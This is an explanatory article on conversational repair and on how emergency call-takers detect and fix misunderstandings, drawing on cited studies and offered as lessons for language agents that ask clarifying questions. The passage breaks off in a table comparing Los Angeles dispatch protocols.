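# Teaching language agents to seek clarification as emergency call-takers do

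## How do people repair misunderstandings in conversation?

Researchers use the term "repair" for the ways people deal with problems of speaking, hearing or understanding in conversation. Everybody does it, mostly without noticing. A speaker breaks off and picks a better word, a listener says "huh?", or a friend says "no, I meant the other one". Repair is part of the job for emergency call-takers, who answer emergency lines and question callers, because the ambulance goes to the address they understood. Engineers who build language agents (systems that use a language model to converse and take actions for a user) face a related problem whenever a request is garbled or could mean two things.

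In an invented example, a man rings an emergency line and says that his father has collapsed at fifteen Mill Lane. The call-taker hears "fifty" and says, "Fifty Mill Lane, five-zero?" The man answers, "No, fifteen, one-five," and the call-taker corrects the address. The man's first "fifteen" is the trouble source, the stretch of talk that the repair deals with. The call-taker's question initiates the repair by pausing the call's main business to return to the number, and the man's answer completes it. The call-taker may have been checking the address without suspecting a mistake. If the call-taker had instead replied, "Okay, what's happened to him?", the call would have continued with no sign of a problem, and the ambulance would have gone to the wrong house.

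These terms come from conversation analysis, a branch of sociology and linguistics that studies recordings of talk. Analysts transcribe the recordings, marking silences in tenths of a second, words cut off halfway, stretched sounds and overlapping speech, and then work through them line by line. *Repair* (Albert and de Ruiter, 2018) explains that analysts limit themselves to the evidence the speakers also had, which is what each person said or did, and when. For example, someone's answer shows how they understood the question. Because of this limit, analysts often cannot say why a person misunderstood, or why they chose to address the misunderstanding.

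### Who starts a repair and who finishes it

The founding study, *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977), uses the word "repair" rather than "correction" because much of what it describes involves no error. For example, people stop to search for a name, or change "the bell" to "the doorbell" when "the bell" would have been enough. People also make obvious mistakes that nobody addresses. An analyst therefore has to look for the places where people stop to deal with something, rather than for errors.

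The person who starts a repair is not always the person who finishes it, which gives four types:

- **Self-initiated self-repair.** The speaker does both: "all the people that were gone this year, I mean this quarter".
- **Self-initiated other-repair.** The speaker starts and the listener finishes. Someone who cannot think of the first name of a man called Watts gets "Dan Watts" from the listener.
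- **Other-initiated self-repair.** The listener signals a problem and the speaker fixes it. Dan says that Al is here today, Roger asks "He is?", and Dan retreats to "Well he was."
- **Other-initiated other-repair.** The listener does both. One speaker says that a group was "playing around" in a gym, and the other puts in "fooling around".

Speakers repair their own talk far more often than listeners repair it for them. Schegloff and his co-authors call this a preference, a technical term that doesn't refer to what people like. It results from the order of turns. A speaker can first fix a problem within the turn where it arises, then in the short gap before anyone else speaks. Most repairs are finished by then. The listener gets the next chance, but usually just points out the problem and leaves the speaker to fix it, even when the listener clearly knows the answer. In one recording Ken mentions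 "that waider over there", Al says "Wait-er?", and Ken says "Waitress, sorry."

Listeners also wait before they start a repair. According to Albert and de Ruiter, later measurements show that these turns take 400 to 600 milliseconds longer to begin than ordinary changes of speaker, which take 100 to 300. The 1977 explanation was that the listener is giving the speaker time to self-correct. Kendrick (2015) set out to test that claim and thought it unclear whether this was the whole reason. The listener may also need the extra time to work out what the other person said.

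Listeners do sometimes correct a speaker outright, usually with some softening ("Quail, I think"). Schegloff and colleagues noticed an apparent exception when adults talk to children, and suggested it may extend to anyone still learning to monitor their own talk.

### What a listener can say

A listener who hasn't heard or understood something can say so in several ways, some more specific about the problem than others. Suppose the man in the invented call has just said, "My father's collapsed at fifteen Mill Lane."

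| The call-taker says | Form | What the caller learns | What the caller has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry?" | Open request | Something went wrong, somewhere | Say it all again |
| "Where?" | Question word | The place is the problem | Give the address again |
| "Fifteen what?" | Part of the turn repeated, plus a question word | The number arrived and the street did not | Give the street |
| "Mill Lane?" | Part of the turn repeated | The call-taker caught these words and is unsure of them | Confirm or correct |
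| "You mean fifty, five-zero?" | Candidate understanding | Exactly what the call-taker has understood | Confirm or correct |

Schegloff and colleagues argued that ways of asking for clarification range from weak to strong, according to how well they locate the trouble. They observed that speakers abandon a weak form halfway through a word to use a stronger one, and that when one attempt fails, the next is usually stronger. In one of their recordings, a speaker says that a cousin "teaches there", and the listener asks "Where", then "Columbia?", then "You mean Manhattan?" The last guess was wrong, but it revealed the confusion, which was between a university and a place.

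An open request, such as "Huh?", is the least specific way to ask for repair. Dingemanse, Torreira and Enfield (2013), in *Is "Huh?" a Universal Word?*, collected 196 instances of "huh?" and its equivalents in ten languages and found the word strikingly similar in all of them. The usual reply is a repetition, sometimes slightly changed, which works better when the listener missed the sound than when they heard every word but could not make sense of them. The speaker has to guess which happened, because the form of the question does not show it. Albert and de Ruiter report that there seems to be no systematic link between the kind of trouble and the form that people choose. In one of the 1977 transcripts, a speaker teases a friend by saying that to "talk" means to get drunk. The friend says "What?", and the speaker justifies the remark by answering "It's Saturday", though the friend was just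 as likely to have wanted a repetition. Speakers can also give up, as Roger does when he asks Ken what he thinks, Ken says "Hm?", and Roger replies "Forget it."

A candidate understanding takes the listener more words than an open request such as "sorry?", but it gives the speaker much less to do. It can also expose an error the listener hasn't noticed, which an open request cannot do because people make one only when they have noticed a problem.

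### How often people do it, and how specific they are

The early work used English conversations. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) extended this work to 12 languages from eight families and five continents in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*. The languages included Mandarin, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. The researchers filmed informal conversations among families and friends, took ten-minute segments from as many interactions as they could so that no one group dominated, and coded every repair that a listener started. They found 2,053 cases in 48.5 hours, about one every 1.4 minutes.

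The researchers sorted the listeners' turns into open requests ("huh?"), requests about a particular part ("who?") and offers of a candidate ("she had a boy?"). These accounted for 92% of cases on average. The estimated chance of an open request was 39% when nothing interfered. It rose to 78% if there was noise during the trouble source, and to 76% if people were talking over each other or the listener was busy with something else. It dropped to 9% when the trouble source was an answer to a question, presumably because the listener already had some idea of what was coming. The chance of a second open request after the first failed was about 17%.

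Dingemanse and colleagues conclude that people ask the most specific clarifying question they can. The selfish choice would always be "huh?", which is short and leaves the work to the other person, but people often do more than that. The exchange takes little effort from either side, since on average the question and its answer together are about as long as the single turn they fix.

I would not assume that this holds for every listener. The study recorded what people said, but inferred from the conditions what they could have said. Later, in *On the division of labor in the maintenance of intersubjectivity*, Sidnell and Vũ (2024) examined 96 repairs in recordings from cafés and restaurants in Hanoi and found that rank mattered too.

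Older speakers regularly used "huh?" and left the younger ones to resolve the problem. Younger speakers tended to repeat what an elder had said and ask for confirmation. The sample had only 19 people, but it suggests that how much work a listener takes on depends partly on who is talking to whom. The figure of 1.4 minutes also doesn't apply to emergency calls, where strangers talk by phone and one of them asks most of the questions.

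### Catching the problem a turn later

Sometimes neither person notices a misunderstanding until the reply. *Repair after Next Turn* (Schegloff, 1992) describes third-position repair, in which one person says something, the other's answer shows a misunderstanding, and the first person corrects it. In a recording from a civil defence headquarters, a press officer asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. The engineer starts pointing and says, "Most of 'em. This, this". The press officer replies that she means the roads, not the shelters, and the engineer says "Oh!" and starts again.

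Such corrections tend to open with "no", then reject the wrong reading ("I don't mean the shelters"), then supply the right one, usually after "I mean". Speakers may leave out some of these parts. If the other person has apologised for something that was never a complaint, the speaker often accepts the apology before correcting them. Schegloff calls third-position repair the last defence of shared understanding that the structure of conversation provides, but it works only if the reply reveals the misunderstanding. In the invented call, the reply "Okay, what's happened to him?" does not reveal it, so the man has nothing to correct.

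Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use "grounding" to mean the joint work of establishing that an utterance has been understood. One person presents an utterance and the other gives evidence of having understood it, until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. Continued attention, "uh huh" and a next turn that fits all count as evidence. People want more evidence when the exact words matter. In British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the phone number back over 70% of the time. One of Clark and Brennan's transcripts closely resembles the invented call: a speaker gives the address "forty-nine Skipton Place", the listener says "Forty-one", the speaker says "Nine, nine", and the listener later reads the whole address back.

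Conversation analysts such as Albert and de Ruiter argue instead that people carry on until something shows a misunderstanding, and then repair it. Clark and Brennan object that people who looked only for signs of misunderstanding would accept much that they had little reason to accept. The difference hardly matters in casual talk, because a fitting reply satisfies both accounts. It matters for a house number, because a reply can fit even when the number is wrong. Reading the number back takes a few more words, but it can save the much greater effort of sending a second ambulance, which is consistent with Clark and Brennan's principle that people try to minimize their combined effort.

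### Three things called a clarifying question

A clarifying question is one that someone asks to settle what another person said, meant or wants before acting on it. Research on language models often uses the phrase, which covers three activities that are easy to confuse.

One kind of repair corrects a mishearing. *Ask, Don't Guess*, a 2026 paper on speech recognition, describes a system that asks the speaker about words the software got wrong. One of its example questions, "What did you say before 'so we'?", works like "Fifteen what?" in that it repeats what was heard and asks for the rest. In some of the failed cases, the software also misrecognised the reply. People on a bad line can mishear the reply too, which is one reason to say "one-five" instead of repeating "fifteen".

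Repair can also resolve an ambiguity, when the listener hears the words correctly but can interpret them in more than one way. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) uses the example "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?", which could refer to more than one adaptation. The paper defines a clarification as a rewording of the question. The rewording must preserve the original meaning and leave exactly one answer, so that some answer *y* has probability 1 given the clarification *c*. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" has a single answer, but it changes the meaning because it is no longer about the snake. A person would probably just ask, "You mean the 1967 film?", which is a candidate understanding and so an ordinary repair.

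The remaining use is asking for information that nobody has given yet. The man says that his father has collapsed, and the call-taker asks, "Is he breathing?" The call-taker understood the man but needs another fact before deciding what to send, so the question is not repair. Conversation analysts call this kind of exchange an insert expansion. EMCA Wiki's *Insert expansion (sequence)*, an entry in an online reference work for the field, describes it as an exchange that the person due to respond starts in service of that response. Some insert expansions address what the other person said, and EMCA Wiki's *Post-first insert expansion (sequence)* defines those by the system of other-initiated repair. "Is he breathing?" instead concerns the decision the call-taker has to make.

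Some questions are hard to classify as repair. Schegloff and colleagues count "Where" as a repair initiation when it follows the news that some people are having a garage sale, although the speaker had mentioned no place. The listener may be treating the announcement as incomplete, or may simply want to know more. A usable test is whether the questioner treats the earlier turn as having failed in some way or accepts it and moves on. By that test, a call-taker can work through a whole protocol, the scripted order of questions for a call, without repairing anything. Similarly, when a language agent asks its user for a missing date, this does not show whether it would notice that it had misheard one.

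## How do emergency call-takers notice and repair misunderstandings?

Call-takers spend most of a call collecting facts, and they repair misunderstandings as they go. Fele (2023), in *Emergency Communication*, describes calls to emergency centres in northern Italy as brief conversations whose main goal is to get help. The caller first asks for help or reports what has happened. The call-taker then asks questions, which Zimmerman (1992), in *The interactional organization of calls for emergency*, called the interrogative series and treated as the centre of the call. The call-taker then grants or refuses the request, and the caller often thanks them before the call ends. In a medical emergency, the call-taker may stay on the line to give instructions until the ambulance arrives.

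The call-taker's first words affect what the caller says next. In *Finding out what's happened*, Cromdal, Landqvist and colleagues (2012) compared two ways of answering Sweden's emergency line, one of them used before a 1994 change in procedure. Callers usually asked for a particular service when the call-taker gave only the emergency number, but usually described the problem when the call-taker also asked what had happened.

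Many ambulance services also script the questions call-takers ask. *Sorry, what did you say?* (Perera, Ball and colleagues, 2020) describes the script used in Western Australia. Call-takers first ask for the exact address and the caller's phone number, then say "tell me exactly what happened". Next, they ask whether the caller is with the patient, how old the patient is, and whether the patient is awake and breathing. If the answers suggest a cardiac arrest, the call-taker says "I'm organising help for you now" and mentions a defibrillator, a device that can restart a normal heartbeat with an electric shock. The call-taker then gives instructions for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), in which the caller pushes down repeatedly on the patient's chest.

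Misunderstandings are most dangerous when they concern the address or the patient's condition, especially breathing. An ambulance crew can correct a wrong age on arrival, but it discovers a wrong address only after driving there. Addresses are also hard to give. Fele found that callers describe a place so that someone else can recognise it, and a description such as "the church square" works only for a listener who knows which town the caller means.

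What the caller must do before the crew arrives depends on the patient's breathing. *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival* (Perera, Birnie and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a cardiac arrest the chance of survival falls by up to 10% for every minute without treatment. A call-taker who wrongly believes the patient is breathing will not start CPR instructions, and taking too long to check delays them. Fele sees this conflict between accuracy and speed throughout emergency calls.

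### Preventing a misunderstanding

*Comprehension checks, clarifications, and corrections in an emergency call* (Osvaldsson, Persson-Thunqvist and Cromdal, 2012) analyses a single recorded call from a 12-year-old girl who was audibly not a native speaker of Swedish. It identifies three practices that the girl and the operator used to prevent misunderstandings, and three more that they used once one of them had failed to understand. The example lines below are invented, from an imaginary call in which a girl reports that her grandmother has fallen.

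Call-takers can prevent misunderstandings by checking that the caller has understood. The operator tells the girl to go down and open the street door for the ambulance, then asks, "Which door are you going to open?" A frightened child can easily say "yes" to an instruction she hasn't understood, so a question that needs more than "yes" is a better check.

People can also check their own understanding. The operator says, "So she fell on the stairs and she can't stand up, is that right?" This has the form of a candidate understanding, although the operator has no particular reason to think anything went wrong. The girl can do the same by asking, "You want me to stay with her?"

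Emergency physicians in Lyon routinely check with callers what they have been told. French callers speak first to an assistant, who may transfer them to a physician. In 46 of 65 transferred calls about patients in cardiac arrest, the physician began by repeating the assistant's information to the caller for confirmation, for example "so your husband uh he's shaking, is that correct". This saved time because the caller did not have to tell the whole story again. Callers sometimes corrected the physician's version or added to it.

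The quickest way for call-takers to check their understanding is to show it in passing. When the girl says that her mother's mother has fallen, the operator asks, "How old is your grandmother?" The girl can hear from "grandmother" how the operator has understood her, and she only has to respond to the word if it is wrong. In the invented Mill Lane call, "Okay, what's happened at fifty Mill Lane?" would have let the man hear the mistake without adding a turn to the call. But the caller has to catch one wrong word in a question about something else.

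The girl's call is one of over 160 calls to the Swedish emergency number collected by a project that Cromdal describes in *Emergency Call Problems*. About half of the calls came from non-native speakers of Swedish. Operators and these callers had trouble understanding each other daily, and they sometimes spent considerable time clarifying questions and answers. The researchers had expected to find a lot of repair, but they were more surprised to find that operators routinely anticipated trouble and made small adjustments to avoid it.

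Recordings are weaker evidence that call-takers prevent misunderstandings than that they repair them. An analyst can point to a question that seems designed to prevent a misunderstanding and explain how it would work. But a misunderstanding that never happens doesn't appear in the recording, so nobody can count how many the call-takers prevented.

### Repairing one that has already happened

When one of them had clearly not understood, the girl and the operator sometimes repeated or paraphrased the words that had caused the problem. In the imaginary call, the operator asks, "Is she conscious?" and the girl says, "Con-?" Repeating "conscious" helps if she didn't hear the word clearly, while asking "Is she awake?" helps if she doesn't know what it means.

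*Managing Medical Emergency Calls* (Hedman, 2016) gives an example of paraphrase from another Swedish call. A doctor is preparing a caller to resuscitate a man with kidney disease in case he stops breathing. The caller says he has never done it, then adds that he has practised mouth-to-mouth on dolls. "You have blown air at least," the doctor replies. "Blown air" is plainer than "mouth-to-mouth" and describes something the caller knows he can do, so it addresses his doubts as well as his understanding.

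If rewording doesn't work, the speakers can find another way to talk about the same thing. A girl who can't answer "Which municipality are you in?" may be able to answer "What's your school called?", and the operator may then be able to work out the municipality from the school's name.

Call-takers can also postpone the problem, as when one says, "Never mind the door code, is she breathing?" and returns to the code later. This is sensible when nobody needs the missing fact yet, and the crew won't need the code until it reaches the door. Postponing the address for long would be much riskier.

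Osvaldsson and colleagues emphasise that both speakers worked to understand each other, even though the operator was in charge of the call. Their study shows turn by turn how each practice works, but because it covers only one call, it cannot show how common the practices are or how often they succeed.

Researchers in Norway studied 25 simulated, unscripted calls between emergency operators and volunteers with whom they had a language barrier. They classified how the operators responded to what they heard. The examples in the table are invented replies to a caller who says, "My husband, he fall, the head."

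| What the operator does | Example | What callers did next |
|---|---|---|
| Implies understanding | "Okay, how old is he?" | Gave new information |
| Displays what they have understood | "He's hit his head?" | Confirmed or corrected it |
| Says that they have not understood | "Sorry, I didn't understand that." | Repeated and rephrased |

Callers followed this pattern systematically, so an operator could largely choose what kind of answer to get. Implying that all is well keeps the call moving, but an error the operator hasn't noticed will probably go uncorrected.

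Simulating the calls put nobody in danger, but it also meant the volunteers didn't face the stress of a real emergency. The reported pattern also excludes two calls that the researchers dropped from the analysis, one for technical reasons and the other, the worst failure they recorded, because it contained a dramatic misunderstanding that the speakers never resolved.

Callers may find this checking frustrating. *112 after your call*, a public information page from SOS Alarm, which handles Sweden's emergency calls, explains that operators may repeat a question to be sure that they have understood. It says the questions do not delay help, because the centre organises the response while the operator is still talking. That is a fair answer about the ambulance, but the questions may still delay CPR, which the caller may not begin until the operator starts giving instructions.

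Sometimes the speakers share too little language for any of these practices to work. In one of Fele's Italian cases, the call-taker brought in a professional interpreter, who heard the caller's account in German, reported it to the call-taker and then spoke to the caller again. Fele argues that the interpreter's work was less to translate than to coordinate what the caller and call-taker meant and understood.

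Colleagues in the control room can help too. Fele's video recordings show exchanges that a recording of the phone line alone would not capture. In one, a call-taker holds up her notes so that the dispatcher, who sends the ambulance, can read them. In another, a dispatcher turns to the call-taker about the location of an incident.

### When the two sides know different things

Cromdal reports that some misunderstandings arose because one speaker had wrong assumptions about what the other knew or could be expected to know. Better language skills would not have prevented these misunderstandings, which were harder to detect than language problems and could take a lot of work to repair.

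In one Swedish call, the operator asked "Where do you want to call?" to find out which service the caller wanted. The question makes sense to someone who knows that the centre handles several services. The caller, who was struggling with Swedish, was trying to describe what had happened and where. They went on misunderstanding each other until a relative with better Swedish took the phone. Cromdal concludes that a misunderstanding is hard to resolve after it has lasted for several turns, particularly when people are upset and short of time. Neither the operator nor the caller could have attempted a third-position repair without first realising that they were pursuing different things.

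Neel's *It's a two way street* examines repair in 101 calls to a South African ambulance call centre. Members of the public made 48 of the calls directly, and staff at a general emergency centre made the other 53 on behalf of people who had called them. A member of the public may be next to the patient but is unlikely to know what the call-taker will ask, while the emergency centre staff probably know the routine better but have the facts second-hand.

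The types and purposes of repair differed between the two sets of calls. Neel found that speakers in both kept reassessing what the other person knew and chose their approach accordingly. Neel also found that calls between people with similar knowledge did not necessarily go more smoothly. The protocol was a bigger constraint, because the more closely call-takers kept to the routine, the less they responded to what the caller was telling them.

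If a caller says, "My father's collapsed and he's not breathing," and a call-taker following the script word for word asks, "Is he breathing?" some minutes later, the caller may reasonably wonder whether anyone was listening. Asking "You said he's not breathing, is that still right?" collects the same fact and shows that the call-taker heard it the first time. Neel does not suggest abandoning the routine, since a centre could not handle many calls without one. Neel says call-takers often use repair to cope with both the protocol and the gaps in knowledge.

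The two kinds of caller differ in more than knowledge. Emergency staff are also calmer, more practised and not related to the patient, which could partly explain the differences in repair between the two sets of calls.

### Listening beyond the answer

Call-takers cannot see the patient, so they pay attention to sounds that the caller may not mention. One of the ten Western Australian call-takers whom Perera and colleagues interviewed described the work as "purely audio". The call-taker said that paramedics can see and touch a patient's skin, while call-takers learn to notice when something "doesn't sound right". Hedman uses the term "risk listening" for a related practice in Swedish calls, in which call-takers listen for possible dangers as well as those the caller reports.

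A person in cardiac arrest may go on gasping for a time, and callers often mistake this ineffective, or agonal, breathing for normal breathing. Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *All sorts of colours of emotions*, interviewed 30 call-handlers from seven UK dispatch centres about what delays CPR. One said that callers sometimes say the patient is breathing when "in the background you can hear that it's agonal". The caller means what they say and the call-taker hears it correctly, so a candidate understanding such as "He's breathing?" would only get another "yes". The call-taker has to notice that the answer doesn't match the background noise.

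Some call-takers ask the caller to say "now" every time the patient takes a breath and judge the rate from the timing, which relies less on the caller's judgement. Callers often say it once and stop. The silence could mean that the patient has stopped breathing or that the caller has stopped reporting, and the call-taker has to ask which. A call-handler with 18 years' experience described having to start the test up to five times.

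Several of the UK call-handlers said that people often confuse "breathing" with "bleeding" on the phone, especially when there is a language barrier. If the call-taker asks "Is he breathing?" and the caller hears "Is he bleeding?", "yes" fits both questions, so neither person has any reason to start a repair. Hedman found that call-takers rely mainly on yes-no questions when asking about acutely ill or injured patients. Callers can answer these quickly, but a one-word answer gives little evidence of which question they heard. A call-taker who suspected the confusion could ask, "Is his chest moving up and down?", which avoids the word "breathing".

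Call-takers also have to judge how much weight to give a caller's own view of the situation. UK callers often said "he's already dead" when CPR might still have helped. An Estonian caller, by contrast, began by saying that she did not have an emergency. She could not get into her grandmother's flat because there were keys in the lock on the inside, and her grandmother was not answering. The call-taker offered a candidate understanding of what the caller had implied, asking "so you think that something might have happened", and the caller said yes.

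Sometimes a call-taker cannot tell whether the caller is listening. One UK call-handler remembered counting out chest compressions while hearing nothing except screaming, unsure whether the caller had the phone to her ear. Four of the call-handlers said, without being asked, that children can be easier to instruct than adults, and one thought this was because children simply answer the questions and follow the instructions.

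These skills seem to take time to develop. A call-handler with a year's experience said that callers can persuade new staff that a patient is breathing, and that audits had found agonal breathing the call-handler had missed. The call-takers in Western Australia are not clinicians. They complete six weeks of training and eight weeks of supervised calls before they work independently, though they can consult a clinician during a shift.

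Interviews are good evidence of what call-takers listen for and why, but poor evidence of how often they are right. Call-takers may never learn about a gasp they missed unless someone audits the call, so they mostly remember the ones they caught. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to compare the call-taker's judgement with what the ambulance crew found.

How a caller sounds can also mislead call-takers. In *Calm down*, Perera and Riou discuss accentism in emergency calls, where call-takers misjudge a caller's competence, confidence or emotional state because of their accent. They note that a non-standard accent alone can create a language barrier, which can delay action.

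### Moving on before the problem is solved

Even a few seconds spent on a repair can be harmful during a cardiac arrest, because the caller could be doing CPR instead. In *The trajectory of repairs in the defibrillator sequence*, Perera, Riou and colleagues (2022) examined how call-takers in 58 emergency calls handled problems that arose in talk about fetching a defibrillator. Call-takers needed to finish the repair, which could include making sure the caller knew what a defibrillator was, to find out whether one was available. But they also had a reason to leave the repair unfinished and get the caller started on CPR, and calls differed in which they did.

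The earlier work on 208 Western Australian calls by Perera and colleagues includes transcripts of two such repairs. In one, the call-taker gives the scripted instruction to send someone for a defibrillator if there is one and to say when it arrives. The call-taker immediately adds a simpler question, "do you have a defibrillator there?", but stumbles over the word "defibrillator". After a second and a half, the caller says, "sorry say again?" The call-taker repeats only the simpler question. After another second and a half, the caller asks, "do I have a what", which narrows the problem to one word. The call-taker says, "A defibrillator," and the caller answers "no".

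In the other transcript, the caller also asks "a what" and hears the word again, but then says, "I don't know what that is." The call-taker now has to decide whether an explanation is worth the time.

The researchers also counted how often such exchanges occurred. Call-takers mentioned a defibrillator in 185 of the 208 calls. In 35 of those calls (19%), the caller's first response was to start a repair. Another 24 callers gave an unrelated reply, such as "I can't feel a pulse", often because the patient had distracted them. These callers did not signal a problem, so the call-taker had to notice it from the reply. The call-taker prompted the caller again and resolved the problem in seven of these 24 calls, and moved on without an answer in ten.

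The counts show how often callers signalled trouble, which a close reading of a few calls cannot do. The researchers coded only the call-taker's prompt and the caller's first response, not the exchange that followed a repair, so they could not count how often repair succeeded. One person did all the coding, although she checked it twice for consistency.

Moving on was often reasonable. About 77% of the patients were in private homes, where few people keep a defibrillator, and only four callers initially confirmed that they had one and would get it. Three of those defibrillators reached the patient and were used.

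However, a defibrillator may matter a great deal when one is available. Bystanders applied one in only 5% of cardiac arrests in Western Australia in 2018, yet 40 of the 172 survivors had received a shock from a bystander. Some of those 40 may have had better chances anyway, for example because someone saw them collapse. The ten calls in which the question went unanswered are too few to show whether moving on changed the outcome for anyone.

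## When does emergency questioning fail, and what improves it?

Call-takers can lose time by asking too many questions or by leaving a repair unfinished. Each question slightly delays the next step, and callers also listen to the questions for signs of whether help is coming and whether the call-taker believes them. Researchers have traced how questioning goes wrong in individual calls, and have compared calls from before and after some emergency services changed their questions or retrained their staff.

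### Questions that sound like a refusal

In *On being heard in emergency calls*, Svennevig (2012) analysed three consecutive calls from the same person in a case that ended in a death. The trouble began with misunderstandings about the patient's location and condition. The operators kept asking questions without showing that they had accepted the request for help. The caller took this as a sign that they might refuse to help, and complained. The operators criticised the caller's behaviour and told them to "calm down". This led to more emotional complaints, and the conflict ended in insults and threats.

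An operator needs an address to send an ambulance, and so sees another question as a step towards help. But a caller who has asked for an ambulance is waiting for a yes or no, which the question doesn't give. Even where operators organise the response while they talk, as in Sweden, the caller can't hear them doing it. The operator could say, "I'll send someone as soon as I know where you are," which accepts the request and still asks for the address.

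*Calling for help* (Spjeldnæs, Nilsen and colleagues, 2023) studied callers' experiences of the Norwegian emergency line. Callers valued being told explicitly that help was on the way. They complained about operators who seemed uninterested or reluctant to send an ambulance, and some found a long series of questions draining, especially when they were the patient. Some said they would wait longer before calling again. Others had learned medical "trigger words" to use next time, which could make those calls harder to assess.

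Callers can often tell from the call-taker's first question how the call is likely to end. Kent and Antaki, in *Police call-takers' first substantive question projects the outcome of the call*, studied 514 calls to a UK police centre (142 on the emergency line, 327 on the non-emergency line and 45 from the fire and ambulance services). They ranked, from most helpful to most sceptical, the first questions call-takers asked after hearing why the person was calling.

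| First question | Example from the calls | What it suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the location | "Where are you please?" | The police will come |
| Asks for more information | "What's going on there please?" | The call-taker has not decided |
| Queries whether this is a police matter | Asking a woman who wants help collecting her belongings if she only wants officers there to prevent a breach of the peace | The police may not help |
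| Repeats the caller's reason back | "What d'you mean he's lying on your doorstep?" | The police will probably not come |

Kent and Antaki argue that by repeating the caller's words in the question about the doorstep, the call-taker was telling her that they were not a reason to send anyone. The question looks like a repair, but the caller had said plainly that a man was lying there, and Kent and Antaki found no sign that the call-taker had trouble hearing or understanding her. She said it again and added that the man was drunk, which did not make the matter sound more urgent. The call-taker then asked whether she knew him. In another call, a man said that his sister had tried to plant drugs on him. The call-taker repeated this back, thanked him for the information and ended the call without taking any details.

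A question about location can cause the opposite problem. One caller reported somebody at the front door with weapons, gave the address and asked the police to be quick, and soon afterwards the line went dead. Kent and Antaki say this is why police call-takers usually gather information before they indicate what they will do. Callers who believe help is coming tend to hang up, and the officers may then arrive knowing too little about the danger.

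The first question does not determine the outcome. One woman opened with "Police at fifteen Nolan Street please", and the call-taker asked what was going on. She explained that her children's father, who had a harassment order against him, was outside and wanted to take them. The call-taker then asked for the address, although the woman had already given it. Both the question and the outcome depend on what the caller reported, so these calls cannot show that a sceptical question causes a refusal. Scepticism is sometimes justified, since people do call the police about things that are not police matters.

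### Answers that hide the problem

Call-takers ask for confirmation to catch misunderstandings, but they can also confirm a mistake. Garcia (2022), in *Interactional challenges for non-native speakers of English in emergency telephone calls*, examined three problematic calls between native English-speaking call-takers and audibly non-native callers. The callers' accents and grammar made it harder for both sides to manage routine exchanges, such as confirming a detail or inviting the caller to tell the story. Garcia found that ordinary repairs and confirmations could leave the two speakers with different understandings without either noticing, and leave the call-taker with wrong or missing information.

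The invented Mill Lane call shows how this could happen. The call-taker asks, "Fifty Mill Lane?" The caller, listening in a second language on a poor line, hears "fifteen" and says yes. The address is still wrong, and now there seems to be no reason to check it again. Garcia chose the three calls because they had gone badly, so they do not show how often confirmation fails.

Native speakers can run into similar trouble when a protocol requires short answers. Ambulance call-takers in England begin by asking whether the patient is breathing, whether they are awake and whether their breathing is noisy. Kirby, Voss and colleagues examined 38 calls to one service in the south-west for *A conversation analytical study of call openings in Emergency Medical Service calls* (2024). All the patients were alive when the call began and went into cardiac arrest before they reached hospital. In half of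 the calls, the caller tried to explain why they were calling while the call-taker was still asking these questions.

In one call, the call-taker got an answer to every question but missed what the caller was trying to say. When asked whether a woman was breathing normally, the caller said "yes well" and began to explain that she had been ill in bed all week and had just fallen off the toilet. The call-taker interrupted to ask if she was awake. The caller said that she was, "but", and was struggling to finish the sentence when the call-taker interrupted again to ask about bleeding. People often begin an answer with "well" when it is not straightforward, and under this protocol the call-taker might not ask about breathing again.

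The researchers deliberately included some calls in which the assessment may have gone wrong, so the figure of one half can't be applied to all emergency calls. The extracts still show why a call-taker should listen to the rest of an answer that starts with yes.

### When repair feeds suspicion

*Where Trouble Starts* (Nattrass and Watermeyer, 2024) traces a South African call in which a long exchange to clear up the address added to the call-taker's doubts about the emergency. A man was calling from a house where someone had attacked his family with an axe. Three died and another survived with a brain injury. A court later convicted the caller of the murders, but the family did need an ambulance.

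The man said he needed an ambulance, then "lots of", and hesitated. The call-taker checked that he wanted an ambulance, then asked for his name and phone number. He said he wasn't sure of the number. She asked who else was in the house, and he had got as far as "everyone else is" when she interrupted to ask for the number again. He had started to describe the scene twice, and she had cut him off both times.

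The address took much longer. The call-taker misheard the street name, the man spelled it, and she read it back correctly. But her computer found a street of that name only in a different area, and when she looked up his phone number, a second system showed another street. She kept asking him to repeat and confirm the address, although this could not fix a problem in the records.

She also asked for landmarks, which Nattrass and Watermeyer describe as an effective and popular method at this centre. In court, she said she had been checking whether he was calling from where he claimed to be. She suspected a prank because he was calm, did not get angry about the delay and did not press her about his family. Pranks made up 15% of the centre's calls over one six-month period, so she had some reason to be wary. She mentioned the police several times, as she had done before to discourage pranksters,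 but she never told him she doubted him.

The man said that someone had attacked his family only after the call-taker asked whether he was the patient. Even then, she told him he did not know the name of his street, though he had given it several times and spelled it out.

Nattrass and Watermeyer suggest that the call-taker might have avoided much of this by getting him to describe the emergency early on. They also warn against using emotion to judge whether a call is genuine. The man's lawyer said his client had spoken slowly to control a stutter. The researchers found the evidence for a stutter inconclusive but thought his hesitations had made him sound less credible. Because he was guilty, he may have had his own reasons for being vague, so it is risky to generalise from how he behaved. The mismatch between the address and the computer, though, could have happened to anyone on that estate.

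Callers with unfamiliar accents may face both difficulties. Perera and Riou cite research in which listeners found speakers with an accent less credible. If that holds in emergency calls, call-takers may be quickest to doubt the callers who need the most repair. Perera and Riou say researchers still know little about how accent bias affects these calls.

### A shorter protocol in Los Angeles

In December 2014, the Los Angeles Fire Department replaced the protocol it had used for 25 years with a shorter one it had written itself. Sanko, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Emergency Medical Dispatch Systems for Performance of Telecommunicator-Assisted Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, compared cardiac arrest calls from January to March 2014 with calls from the same months of 2015. Reviewers from outside the department listened to 597 recordings and noted whether the call-taker guided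 someone through chest compressions and how long each step took. They judged that 61 of the callers had limited English.

| | Limited English, 2014 | Limited English, 2015 | Proficient English, 2014 | Proficient English, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 26 | 35 | 263 | 273 |
| Phone-guided CPR | 28% | 69% | 55% | 67% |
| Average time to recognise the arrest | 170 seconds | 100 seconds | 107 seconds | 73 seconds |
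| Average time to send help | 110 seconds | 78 seconds | 75 seconds | 55 seconds |

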